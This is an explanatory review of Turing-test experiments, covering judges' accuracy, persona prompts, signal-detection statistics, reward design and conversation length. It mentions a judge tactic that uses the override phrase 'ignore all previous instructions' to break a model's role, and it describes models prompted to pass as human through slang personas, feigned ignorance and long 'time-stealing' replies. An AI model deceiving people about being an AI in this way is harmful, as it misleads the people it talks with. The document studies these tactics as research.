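Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, but each group had only 60 to 76 games per machine. With both groups combined, GPT-4.5 won 35% of its games and ELIZA won 23%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.03). GPT-4.5 was therefore probably somewhat harder to detect than ELIZA even without a persona, though the gap is smaller than one would expect between systems built about sixty years apart.

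### What judges asked

Jones and Bergen classified each judge's questions, and a game could fall into several categories. Judges made small talk about the witness's day or personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, emotions, experiences or humour in 50%. In 19%, they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% they tested whether the witness knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game's screen. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, although Turing's examples were mostly of this kind.

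Judges were most accurate when they used one of two less common approaches. Some typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, and others tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its role. Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish for unmasking the 1991 Loebner winner. Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models handle questions about experience well because their training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or feel the wind on their face.

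The judges chose their own questions, so these results are a weak basis for advice on what to ask. Jones and Bergen point out that the judges who thought of a jailbreak may have been more skilful, and might have done as well with other questions. The machine's behaviour could also have influenced what judges asked. A judge who gets a bizarre answer from ELIZA may type nonsense back, and nonsense will then seem effective because judges used it on the easiest machine to identify.

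Another reason for caution is that asking about human experiences was one of the better strategies in Jones and Bergen's earlier GPT-4 experiment but one of the worst in the three-party experiments. Judges who used it in the earlier experiment were right 75% of the time. The question may have become less useful because the models, prompts and layout had all changed, but the ranking may also be unstable because there were so few games per strategy. Judges who accused the witness of being an AI had the highest accuracy in the earlier experiment, 80%. Jones and Bergen noted that people tend to make this accusation after they have already worked out the answer. They proposed that researchers tell judges which technique to use. If the researchers assigned the techniques at random, a difference in accuracy would show which ones work.

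### The reasons they gave

Judges mostly explained their decisions by how a witness wrote or behaved in conversation. In the three-party experiments, Jones and Bergen classified 27% of the reasons as linguistic style, including typos and tone, and 23% as the flow of the exchange, such as when a witness "kept avoiding questions". Many other judges reported only a gut feeling.

The reasons that most often accompanied correct decisions were less about style. One kind concerned how directly a witness dealt with questions. For example, a judge might notice that a witness always answered questions with questions. The other kind concerned ignorance, as when a judge chose a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something that any AI should know. Turing gave a wrong sum as an example of a mistake that a machine would have to imitate, but a language model may have to feign ignorance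 on almost every subject.

This also helps explain how a persona works. Bergen says in UC San Diego's press release that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make rather than by showing how much they knew. A judge who treats ignorance as a sign of humanity will usually be right against a model that answers everything, but may be wrong against one playing a vague and uninterested teenager. How often each reason succeeded depends on the mix of machines in the experiment, and is of little help in deciding how to question a model whose prompt was written with that reason in mind.

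### Why the students did better

The students were right in 61% of their games and the Prolific workers in 47%. The students did better against each of the six machines, with gaps from 6 percentage points (GPT-4.5 with the persona) to 21 (Llama without it). This is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Jones and Bergen suspect that the students benefited from common ground with the human witnesses, who attended the same university and were about the same age. The students could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. The prompt gave the models the psychology timetable but could hardly cover everything students know about their campus. Even so, the students chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student in 74 of 107 games.

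The students also set logic and maths problems more often, while the Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or invited the witness to say something taboo. This difference can't be the main reason for the gap, because when Jones and Bergen compared games in which the two groups had used the same strategy, the students were more accurate with all but one strategy.

Differences in effort could have contributed, since the Prolific workers also did worse against ELIZA. But inattention only moves accuracy toward 50%, so it can't explain why they chose Llama with the persona over a real person in 65% of games.

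The persona of a young person who uses slang may have stood out more when the human witnesses were 39 on average. Among students, both witnesses would sound young, so the persona would have less of an advantage. This may account for some of Llama's 19-point gap between the groups, but it can't account for the 21-point gap Llama showed without the persona, so the persona's age is at best a secondary factor.

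Greater familiarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Within each group, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate. Age didn't predict accuracy within either group, but this is informative only for the Prolific workers, since nearly all the students were within a few years of 21. Common ground remains the most plausible explanation, but the groups differed in so many ways that these experiments can't confirm it. A direct test would randomly pair students with either fellow students or strangers, then compare how often they identify the same machine.

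The human witnesses changed along with the judges. The score in a three-party test depends on how convincing the human witness is, and San Diego students may have been better at proving to one another that they were real. If so, some of the judges' apparent skill was due to the witnesses.

### What ELIZA's 31 wins mean

One explanation for ELIZA's 31 wins in 133 games is that some judges were gullible or weren't paying attention. The tendency to credit such a simple program with understanding is called the ELIZA effect, and critics of the Turing test have long argued that it makes human judges unreliable.

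Jones and Bergen also found that many judges who thought ELIZA was the person did so because it didn't behave like the AI they knew. One thought the witness was being sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. Judges who have used ChatGPT expect a machine to be polite, helpful and fluent. ELIZA is none of these, so a judge may decide by elimination that the evasive, faintly hostile witness is the person.

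This differs from the original ELIZA effect, in which Weizenbaum's users read understanding into a program that had none. These judges may have found ELIZA's answers poor and still concluded that a person had written them. ELIZA and GPT-4o won almost equally often, even though GPT-4o can discuss nearly any subject and ELIZA can discuss none. Their similar scores don't mean that they are similarly capable, or even that judges made the same mistake about both.

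Some of ELIZA's wins surely came from carelessness, but the judges' published reasons can't establish how many. People can invent a reason after picking at random, and the judges were required to give one. The data, including full transcripts, are public, so other researchers could at least check whether the judges who chose ELIZA wrote shorter messages or decided sooner than the rest.

### Criticisms of the design

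In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) offer the most detailed criticism, responding to the preprint of the three-party study. They want researchers to keep the Turing test and make it harder. They object that judges played several rounds, that participants switched between judging and being judged, that correct answers earned no reward, and that no quiz checked whether participants understood the rules. They also consider the chats too short and take ELIZA's success as a sign that the whole setup was faulty.

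Repeated rounds and changing roles are unlikely to be why people mistook ELIZA for a person. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 GPT-4 experiment, each of the 500 participants had one role and played one round, and ELIZA still passed as human in 22% of its games. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the later 23%, because judges in the 2024 experiment had only one partner.

Rahimov and colleagues worry that a judge who catches one machine will look for the same behaviour in the next round and miss a different model. Judges did face this risk, since each met up to four different machines, but they never learned whether they had caught one, which would make it harder to settle on a theory. Rahimov and colleagues also state that detection got worse as the rounds went on. Jones and Bergen report that the number of games completed had a significant effect on accuracy among the Prolific workers but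 not among the students. In their public test of 2023, people who had played more games were more accurate. The simplest way to resolve the question would be to analyse only each judge's first game, which the public data should allow.

Participants switched roles, and some may have become confused. A confused judge adds guesses, but a human witness who thinks the aim is to sound like a machine will lose to the AI, which could push accuracy below 50%. If such witnesses had been common, however, they would have lost to any opponent, and the human witnesses beat GPT-4o and ELIZA in 200 of 258 games.

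Switching roles may even have helped the judges, because anyone who has just spent five minutes trying to prove they are human has some idea of how a real person answers these questions. Jones and Bergen's design can't separate this benefit from any confusion the switching caused, but the objection is based only on the confusion.

A comprehension quiz would have been easy to add and useful, but its absence can't explain GPT-4.5's success. In the worst case, every judge who chose ELIZA had misread the task and was deliberately picking the AI, which would mean about 23% of judges had the task backwards. If the same share did so in GPT-4.5's games, correcting for it would raise GPT-4.5's win rate from 73% to about 93%. Misunderstandings of this kind, like random clicking, pull every result toward 50%. They are a serious problem for a claim based on a result near 50%, such as Llama's against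 the students, but a much smaller one for a win rate far above it.

The lack of a reward is the most serious of these objections. Students received course credit and Prolific workers received payment whether or not they judged correctly. Careless judges alone couldn't have produced GPT-4.5's 73%, but careless witnesses might have contributed to it. A person who gives short, bored answers to a stranger's small talk may be less convincing than a model instructed only to convince. Jones and Bergen suggest that future experiments offer incentives, mainly to improve the judging, but incentives may matter at least as much for the witnesses.

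For their own test, Rahimov and colleagues recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, gave each one role, and screened out inattentive people with a short quiz. The judge talked with a person and a machine at once for five minutes. If the judge was right, both the judge and the human witness earned an extra 50 cents, which doubled their pay. The median chat had 14 messages, compared with eight in San Diego. Judges were right in 22 of 31 games (71%) when the machine was prompted to imitate a person, including hesitation and the occasional typo, and in 27 of 29 without that prompt.

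For comparison, they also ran a "simple" version with one two-minute chat, no quiz and no bonus. Judges were right in 18 of 41 games with the humanlike prompt and 28 of 41 without it. The printed chi-squared values don't match these counts, but recalculating them from the counts still gives a significant difference between the simple version and the main one (p is about 0.02 with the prompt and 0.01 without it).

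This shows that some combination of changes made the machine easier to catch, but not which ones, because the better version added a second partner for comparison, more time, a quiz and a bonus all at once. In the simple version, the partner was always an AI, so a judge's accuracy was just the rate at which they answered "AI". A more suspicious group of judges would have scored higher without being any better at telling machines from humans.

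The 71% also can't be compared with the San Diego results to show that a quiz and a bonus would have exposed GPT-4.5. Rahimov and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), while Jones and Bergen's Llama had 405 billion. The 71% also comes from only 31 games, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 53% to 84%. Testing whether rewards matter would require using the same machine with and without them.

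Rahimov and colleagues also argue that a machine should never outperform people in a Turing test, so an accuracy below 50% means the experimenters did something wrong. They make this claim about the 2024 experiment, but it would apply even more strongly to the later ones. However, judges with a mistaken idea of how people write can score below 50% even in a perfectly run experiment. As Jones and Bergen note, real people would also differ if they competed with one another, and some would win most of their games. A low score is a good reason to check the instructions and the human witnesses, but it doesn't by itself show a fault in either.

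Rahimov and colleagues could have learned more about their improvements by including ELIZA. If judges who had taken a quiz and had 50 cents at stake had identified it as the machine in, say, 95% of games rather than 77%, this would have been good evidence that the San Diego judges were not trying hard enough.

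## Tests with only one conversation partner

In a single-partner test, the judge must decide whether a witness is human without seeing how a real person answers the same questions. If the witness claims to have spent the morning doing laundry, the judge can only compare this with how they remember or imagine strangers talking. The judge also has to guess what share of the witnesses in the experiment are machines.

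Tests with one conversation partner need fewer people online at once, and Jones and Bergen point out that a machine's score doesn't depend on how convincing a rival human witness is. They are also closer to ordinary life, where someone who gets a message from a stranger rarely has a second stranger for comparison. But the results are harder to interpret, because a machine's pass rate (the share of its games in which the judge answers "human") also depends on how readily judges give that answer to anyone.

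### "Human or Not?"

The largest test of this kind was an online game from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that over 1.5 million people played it in its first month and made more than 10 million guesses. Players chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot. They took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message, which could be up to 100 characters long. Each side usually sent four or five messages, so players typically judged their partner on at most 500 characters.

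The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. Each played a character, usually with a name, a job and a home town, and many made spelling mistakes. Some received local news and weather, and some left the chat if the other player was offensive.

Players were right in 68% of games, recognising 73% of the people they met and 60% of the bots. Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% as not much higher than chance, but this assumes that a guessing player would say "human" half the time. The three percentages are consistent only if people made up about 62% of the partners (between 54% and 69%, allowing for rounding), although they also write that players met AI at least half the time. With 62% people, players answered "human" in about 60% of games. Someone who said "human" that often at random would catch only 40% of the bots, so the players did much better than guessing.

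The overall score of 68% is only about six points above the roughly 62% that a player would have scored by always answering "human". Jannai and colleagues compare the 68% with Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, but he made that forecast for a game with two witnesses. The players' sensitivity (d') was about 0.87, which corresponds to 73% accuracy in a forced choice between a person and a bot. By that estimate, these bots would have fallen just short of Turing's forecast, even though the chats were less than half as long as the ones he had in mind.

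Jannai and colleagues also report results for players who behaved in particular ways. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their percentages. A more negative response bias (c) means a stronger tendency to answer "human".

| Players | People recognised | Bots recognised | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 73% | 60% | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Were very polite | 80.9% | 52.2% | 0.93 | −0.41 |
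| Talked about social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% | 0.97 | −0.35 |
| Used AI-like phrases themselves | 80.5% | 54.6% | 0.98 | −0.37 |
| Made requests that AI usually refuses | 74.8% | 64.9% | 1.05 | −0.14 |
| Were rude or vulgar | 76.2% | 63.6% | 1.06 | −0.18 |

Very polite players caught barely half of the bots, mainly because they were readier to answer "human". They also recognised more people than average, and were no worse than players in general at telling bots from people. Rude players caught 11 percentage points more bots than polite ones did, mostly because they were less ready to answer "human".

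Many players evidently expected machines to be polite and strangers on the internet to be rude. Human partners recognised rude players as human 87% of the time, but very polite players only 69% of the time. Players caught vulgar bots just 52% of the time. A judge who could compare a polite person with a polite machine would have to use something other than politeness to tell them apart.

Players had no fixed roles, and some decided to imitate a bot. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages written by people. Partners recognised 75% of the people who used such phrases, compared with 73% of humans overall. The imitators who fooled their partners often copied replies that bots had given them in earlier games.

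### Why 54% doesn't mean "indistinguishable"

Jones and Bergen's GPT-4 experiment was much smaller but better controlled, with five-minute chats, separate roles and one game per participant. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the final version in 2025 with Ishika Rathi and Sydney Taylor. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%.

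Judges who can't tell a machine from a person will call both human equally often, whatever that rate is. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges called real people human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 had to match that rate. The paper's title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, rests instead on comparing GPT-4's 54% pass rate with 50%. Jones and Bergen argue that a 50% pass rate indicates that judges are no better than chance at identifying a machine, which would be right if judges also called real people human half the time.

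Converting the two rates to z-scores gives 0.44 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4, so d' is 0.34 for GPT-4, compared with 1.21 for ELIZA. In a forced choice, these values correspond to an accuracy of about 60% against GPT-4 and 80% against ELIZA. The ELIZA figure is close to the 77% that judges achieved in the later three-party games, so the conversion seems reasonable.

Equally perceptive judges could have given GPT-4 a very different pass rate. With the same d' of 0.34, judges trusting enough to call 90% of real people human would have passed GPT-4 83% of the time. More suspicious judges, who called only 50% of real people human, would have passed it 37% of the time.

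The 13-point gap between people and GPT-4 could more easily be due to chance than the preprint suggests. The preprint reports a p-value of 0.017, but its percentages and group sizes imply 68 "human" verdicts in 101 games for people and 54 in 100 for GPT-4. Those counts give z = 1.93 and a p-value of 0.054. Comparing people with GPT-3.5 gives the printed result, so the preprint probably used the wrong model in the comparison. The 95% interval for d' runs from about 0 to 0.7. This experiment alone therefore can't settle whether judges could tell GPT-4 from a person.

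Better evidence comes from the public online test that Jones and Bergen ran in 2023 with almost the same persona prompt. Most of GPT-4's games with this prompt were against first-time judges, while real people faced experienced judges more often than GPT-4 did, so the fairest comparison uses only judges' first games. In those games, judges called real people human in 63% of 308 games and GPT-4 human in 51% of 709. That gives a d' of about 0.31, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments. The players were volunteers, and some human witnesses pretended to be AI, which would have made the gap smaller. Judges could probably tell this version of GPT-4 from a person, though not well.

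In that earlier paper, Jones and Bergen considered using the human pass rate as a benchmark. They thought it might be unfair, because the machine has to deceive the judge while the person only has to be honest. That difference doesn't matter when the test is meant to show whether judges can tell the two apart, though it would if the test compared the witnesses' skill.

The 2025 version adds a second experiment, with undergraduates, in which Jones and Bergen gave the same prompt to GPT-4o. Judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time and real people human 71% of the time, a d' of about −0.2. GPT-4o reached the human benchmark that GPT-4 had missed. A 50% pass mark hides this difference because both models exceed it.

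Researchers still use the 50% mark. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a test of AI systems that talk aloud, in which people listen to recorded dialogues and decide whether one of the speakers is human. It treats a pass rate above 50% as a sign that listeners can't distinguish the system from a person. But if listeners called real speakers human 80% of the time and the system human 55% of the time, the system would meet this standard even though listeners could tell the two apart quite well (d' = 0.72).

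*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) takes a better approach by calculating sensitivity and response bias from judges' answers about both people and AI. Judges could also answer "not sure", but the analysis excludes those answers from both measures. Excluding them can change results substantially. For example, if 40 of 100 judges call a machine human, 40 call it AI and 20 aren't sure, its pass rate is 40% if the unsure judges count and 50% if they don't. Researchers who allow this answer should report how often judges gave it for people and for machines.

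### How many partners are machines

A judge with one partner has reason to consider, before the chat starts, how likely that partner is to be a machine. If nine in ten partners are machines, the judge needs strong evidence to justify answering "human". If only one in ten is, a conversation without such evidence should usually still lead the judge to answer "human".

In the GPT-4 experiment, Jones and Bergen told participants that the software would match them at random with a human or an AI. Many would probably assume the chances were equal, but only about a quarter of the judges had a human partner. Judges answered "human" in about 49% of games, roughly what one would expect if they assumed an even split. They were right in about 60% of games overall, while a judge who always answered "AI" would have been right in about 75%.

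If Jones and Bergen had told judges the true odds, the judges would probably have answered "AI" more often. That would have lowered GPT-4's pass rate without any change in how it wrote, and probably the human pass rate too. Sensitivity, which measures how well judges distinguish AI from humans, is more useful here because a change in the judges' expectations needn't affect it.

In the public test, players could learn the odds because the website revealed the partner's identity after every game. Often nobody else was online, so some players met one machine after another. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 of the 6,845 games because the judge's previous three partners had all been machines, and feedback suggested that such players had come to expect an AI. In the remaining games, only 17% of the partners were human.

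Jones and Bergen report that players leaned toward answering "AI", perhaps because they hated the idea of being fooled or assumed that few humans were online. But the partner was a machine in 83% of the games, so players who usually answered "AI" may simply have known how common machines were.

Turing anticipated part of this problem. In the 1952 radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), he says that each jury must judge "quite a number of times" and must sometimes really face a man. Jurors who call every partner a machine will then make some mistakes. But Turing doesn't specify how often the man should appear, and a jury that rarely meets one can still do well by always answering "machine". Using equal numbers of men and machines would prevent this, and telling judges about the even split would spare them from guessing the odds.

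### The Ariel University comparison

Rahimov and colleagues at Ariel University in Israel compared a simple test with one partner to an enhanced test with two. They left real people out of the simple test because they considered those conversations irrelevant to their aims, so the comparison has no human pass rate. With the humanlike prompt, 44% of participants answered "AI" about Llama 3.2 1B, but it is impossible to calculate their sensitivity without knowing how many would have said the same about a person.

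Judges in the enhanced test, who also had more time, a quiz and a bonus, identified the model 71% of the time, but this doesn't show that they were any better at detection. In a forced choice, 71% accuracy corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.78. Participants in the simple test would have had the same sensitivity if they had called about 82% of real people human. That is more than the 63% to 73% in the experiments described above, but it is plausible for paid workers in a two-minute chat. The whole rise from 44% to 71% would then come from replacing a "human or AI" question with a forced choice.

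Rahimov and colleagues report chi-squared values of 6.21 with the humanlike prompt and 4.97 without it, but the counts give 5.24 and 6.21. They seem to have printed the value for the comparison without the prompt as the value for the one with it. That would not explain 4.97, which matches neither comparison.

The accuracy figures by age can't be right either. In the enhanced test without the humanlike prompt, the figures for younger and older participants are both below 50%, although 27 of the 29 participants were correct. The paper concludes that age and experience with AI influence people's ability to detect it, but it found no significant effect of age.

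Comparisons within each test are easier to interpret because only the model's prompt changes. In the simple test, the humanlike prompt reduced the share of "AI" answers from 68% to 44% (p = 0.026). In the enhanced test, it reduced accuracy from 93% to 71% (p = 0.027). If the groups of participants were otherwise alike, the prompt made even this very small model harder to detect in both formats.

Researchers could test the effect of a second partner by randomly assigning judges to one partner or two and giving everyone the same quiz, bonus and time per conversation. Half of the partners in the single-partner version would have to be human.

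### Rewards for judges

Most of these judges had little to gain from being right. "Human or Not?" showed players how many of their guesses were correct but had no leaderboard, because Jannai and colleagues wanted to discourage people from gaming the system. In the 2023 public test, Jones and Bergen offered no reward and acknowledged that judges and witnesses may not have been motivated to perform well.

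A reward for correct answers should encourage judges to pay attention, but in a single-partner test it also encourages them to work out how common machines are. If three quarters of the partners are machines and the machines are hard to detect, a judge who wants the reward should answer "AI" nearly every time. The speech test in *Human or Machine?* awards points for accuracy and ranks players on a public leaderboard, so its players have this incentive whenever the mix of humans and machines is uneven. With an even mix, giving the same answer every time earns no more than guessing.

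Paying participants can also attract people who only want the money. Rahimov and colleagues report that some workers tried to get around the task despite the quiz, and suggest that payment may have encouraged strategic guessing.

Witnesses also need a reason to try, since a bored or joking person lowers the human pass rate and makes the machine look better. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) paid both sides in a three-party game in which a judge had to tell someone they knew from an impersonator. The judge and the real person got $5 each if the judge was right, and the impersonator got $10 otherwise. In a single-partner test, researchers could pay human witnesses whenever the judge calls them human, so that anyone who pretends to be a bot loses money. None of these experiments varied the reward alone, so they don't show how much difference it makes.

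## Longer conversations

In the San Diego three-party games, a typical judge got only about four replies from each witness. With more time, judges could ask more questions, so accuracy near 50% after five minutes may just mean that they had too little evidence. How much a longer chat should help depends on how evidence accumulates during a conversation.

### What more exchanges should do in theory

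An exchange here means one message from the judge and the witness's reply. In the simplest model, every exchange gives the judge a small piece of evidence, equally informative each time and independent of the rest. The evidence then grows in proportion to the number of exchanges, n, but the random variation that obscures it grows only with √n. Sensitivity therefore grows with √n too:

d' after n exchanges = √n × d' per exchange

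If a judge's sensitivity (d') is 0.2 per exchange, a judge who sees one exchange with each witness would be right 56% of the time in a forced choice. Doubling d' takes four times as many exchanges, so after 4 exchanges d' would be 0.4 and accuracy 61%. After 11 exchanges, d' would be 0.66 and accuracy 68%.

The most doubtful assumption is that each exchange gives independent evidence. If a machine types in lower-case slang throughout, a judge who noticed this in the first reply learns little from seeing it in the tenth. When the evidence from any two exchanges has correlation r, the multiplier shrinks from √n to √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r)). With r = 0.2, accuracy never gets much above 62%, however long the conversation.

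Some exchanges may also reveal much more than others. A machine could seem human until it contradicts itself or repeats a sentence word for word, and one such slip may be enough to identify it. If each exchange has an independent 5% chance of producing an unmistakable slip, and judges guess at random when they see none, accuracy after n exchanges is 1 − ½ × 0.95<sup>n</sup>.

| Exchanges with each witness | Independent evidence | Correlated evidence (r = 0.2) | Occasional decisive slip |
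|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| 11 | 68% | 61% | 72% |
| 88 | 91% | 62% | 99% |

The three versions are hard to tell apart after 4 exchanges but differ widely after 88, so the result of a five-minute test is a poor guide to what would happen in a conversation lasting hours.

All three assume that judges remember what they have read, stay attentive and interpret the evidence correctly. Judges who take slang as proof that a speaker is human have a negative d' against a machine that uses it. More of the same evidence would make them more confident in the wrong answer and lower their accuracy.

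### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen repeated their three-party test with a 15-minute limit. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, played 396 games. Each person played two rounds as judge and two as witness, and nobody could end a game early. The median conversation had 22 messages, compared with 8 in the five-minute games.

With the persona prompt, GPT-5, used in place of GPT-4.5, won 89 of 150 games (59%), and Llama 3.1 won 84 of 151 (56%). ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not produce the five-minute findings and that both language models pass the longer test.

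The counts support the claim that these judges still couldn't pick out the machine. The 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 37% to 52% against Llama and from 33% to 49% against GPT-5, so the data rule out accuracy as high as 60%. The evidence that GPT-5 did better than the real people is weaker. The p-value was 0.023, or 0.05 after Jones and Bergen corrected for running several tests.

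The extra time may still have made a difference. Prolific judges faced Llama and ELIZA at both lengths, and they did better against both in the longer games.

| Machine | Judges right, 5-minute limit | Judges right, 15 minutes | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 49 of 139 (35.3%) | 67 of 151 (44.4%) | +9.1 |
| ELIZA | 53 of 73 (72.6%) | 79 of 95 (83.2%) | +10.6 |

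Neither increase is significant alone (p is about 0.11 for Llama and 0.10 for ELIZA). A test that combines them gives a p-value of about 0.03, but the idea of combining them came from looking at the results, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence.

The simple model fits the ELIZA results well. If d' grows with the square root of the number of exchanges, accuracy of 72.6% after 4 exchanges should rise to 84% after 11, and the judges scored 83.2%. This single match is weak evidence, since the 95% interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%. But ELIZA has a small stock of replies and tends to repeat itself, so it makes sense that judges would identify it more easily in a longer chat.

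For Llama, the model predicts a change in the wrong direction. The five-minute judges mostly took Llama for the human, so 11 exchanges of the same misleading evidence should have lowered accuracy to about 27%, but it rose from 35% to 44%. Perhaps the later exchanges contained evidence that Llama was the machine, which partly offset the good first impression. Boredom could also have moved accuracy toward 50%, but bored judges should have done worse against ELIZA, and these judges did better. Temtsin and colleagues, who think that time limits favour the machine, point to Llama's shrinking margin and ask whether a still longer game would remove it. The question is reasonable, though accuracy could just as well level off at 50% as keep climbing.

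A more basic weakness of the comparison is that Jones and Bergen did not randomly assign people to five or 15 minutes. They ran the longer games months later with different people, who may have had more experience of chatbots by then. These participants also played half as many rounds and met a different mix of machines, which included no language models without a persona. The human witnesses were different too, and a person who seems dull over four messages may become quite convincing over eleven. Any of these differences could have shifted the results by several percentage points.

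GPT-5's 59% is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific judges. But GPT-5 never played a five-minute game in this series, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the game's length.

### Minutes and messages

A time limit doesn't determine how much evidence a judge gets. Rahimov and colleagues' five-minute chats had 14 messages each, so their judges saw about seven exchanges in the time that San Diego judges saw four. If each exchange gave independent evidence with a d' of 0.2, the three extra exchanges alone would raise accuracy from 61% to 65%. The 15-minute games lasted about 3.6 times as long as the median five-minute game but had only 2.75 times as many messages.

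The witnesses also affect the pace. Slow typists use up the judge's time, as do the artificial delays before a machine's replies. Temtsin and colleagues mention a strategy called "stealing time", in which a chatbot writes long answers to leave the judge time for fewer questions. The 300-character limit in San Diego restricts this, but the strategy would help a chatbot in a timed test with no cap on message length.

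The number of messages is a better measure of how much evidence a judge has than the number of minutes, but it is still crude. Ten exchanges about the weather may reveal less than one well-chosen question. A judge who has to stay for 15 minutes after making up their mind will probably fill the time with small talk, which adds messages but little evidence.

### When judges can stop early

Comparing short and long games within one experiment may not settle whether length matters. In their five-minute games, Jones and Bergen found no significant relationship between duration and accuracy overall (p = 0.17). Judges were less accurate in longer games against ELIZA (p = 0.038) and more accurate in longer games against Llama (p = 0.0125).

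Those judges could press a button to give their verdict early, so a game's length depended partly on how easy it was to judge. In a hypothetical set of 100 games with a five-minute limit, the machine does something odd at once in 50, and the judges stop after two minutes and are right 95% of the time. In the other 50, nothing odd happens. These judges would be right 55% of the time if they had to decide after two minutes, but they use all five and reach 65%. Comparing the two sets of games would suggest that talking longer lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, even though the extra three minutes raised accuracy by ten points in the games that used them.

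This may have happened with ELIZA, with judges who saw through it stopping and puzzled judges continuing. The opposite bias is also possible. If bored judges guess and leave after a minute, short games look inaccurate, and longer games then look useful even if the judges differed only in how much they cared. The positive relationship for Llama could come from this bias or from a real benefit of time. With several machines to test, one or two p-values of this size are also not very surprising.

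Removing the button solves only part of the problem. In games fixed at 15 minutes, Jones and Bergen found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy (all p > 0.5). But judges and witnesses still chose how many messages to send. A judge who writes three careful questions may learn as much as one who sends fifteen quick remarks, so the message count could be unrelated to accuracy even if every judge would have benefited from more exchanges. To measure the effect of length, a study would need to assign each game a random number of exchanges, say 4, 11 or 30, and ask for a verdict only at the end.

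### Games with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues set no limit on conversation length in their machine game at the University of Canterbury. Judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in 36 of 37 games, or 97% (95% interval 88% to 100%). One sentence in their results mistakenly attributes this score to the man-woman game, but the rest of the paper makes clear that it comes from the machine game.

The organisers brought participants to the university. The judge sat in one room with a separate laptop for each chat, and the human witness sat in another. Before the game, judges practised on a dummy chatbot and rehearsed recording their decision by putting sticky notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the two laptops. Each person took part once. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students from the machine game, in line with Turing's rule against expert jurors.

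The machine games lasted a median of about 12 minutes and a mean of 14. Only four games ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits may explain why other experiments reported a pass. Rahimov and colleagues cite the result as evidence that longer conversations improve detection.

The Canterbury experiment can't show this, because it had no short version for comparison. Temtsin and colleagues tested whether the length of a game predicted a correct answer and found no significant effect. But judges made only one mistake in the machine games, so that analysis depends almost entirely on the man-woman games. Judges could also stop whenever they liked, as in San Diego, which makes the null result hard to interpret. If judges keep asking questions until they feel sure enough, hard games run longer without being any less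 accurate, and a real benefit of time would not show up as a correlation.

More time alone doesn't make judges accurate. The man-woman games lasted about 24 minutes on average, and judges were right only 43% of the time.

In a much smaller 2025 experiment, often mentioned alongside this one, ten judges each had WhatsApp conversations with ChatGPT-4 and a person for about seven minutes, and nine identified the machine. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) disputes the conclusion that the model failed. The seven minutes could refer to one conversation or to both. Giunti treats the chats as successive, but Temtsin and colleagues note that the report doesn't specify this. If they were successive, judges had to compare the second witness with their memory of the first.

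Nine right out of ten is decent evidence that the judges weren't guessing, but it is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The published figure of 0.98% is the probability of getting exactly nine out of ten right by guessing, though Temtsin and colleagues describe it as the probability that ChatGPT-4 would pass the test.

### Why 97% in one test and 44% in another

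| Experiment | Machine | Length | Judges | Judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | No limit, median 12 minutes | University members, in person | 36 of 37 (97%) |
| WhatsApp games | ChatGPT-4 | About 7 minutes | Ten judges | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | Prolific workers | 67 of 151 (44%) |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | Prolific workers | 61 of 150 (41%) |
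| Jones and Bergen, shorter games | GPT-4o without persona | Up to 5 minutes | Students | 45 of 54 (83%) |

Time can't be the main reason for the gap in accuracy. The 15-minute games were longer than most of the Canterbury games, yet accuracy was less than half as high. Most of the Canterbury judges finished in under 15 minutes and were almost always right. Temtsin and colleagues object that even 15 minutes is an artificial limit, and it would have cut short roughly two in five of their games.

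The prompt is a better candidate. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be a student at their university, to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", to reply to questions strictly and to seldom ask any of its own. They also told it to make frequent grammatical errors. Formal answers full of mistakes are an odd combination, and very unlike the vague slang of the San Diego persona. They also told the model to pause before each answer, but a language model can't delay its own reply. If the chat software didn't add the delay, the speed of the answers alone could have exposed the machine.

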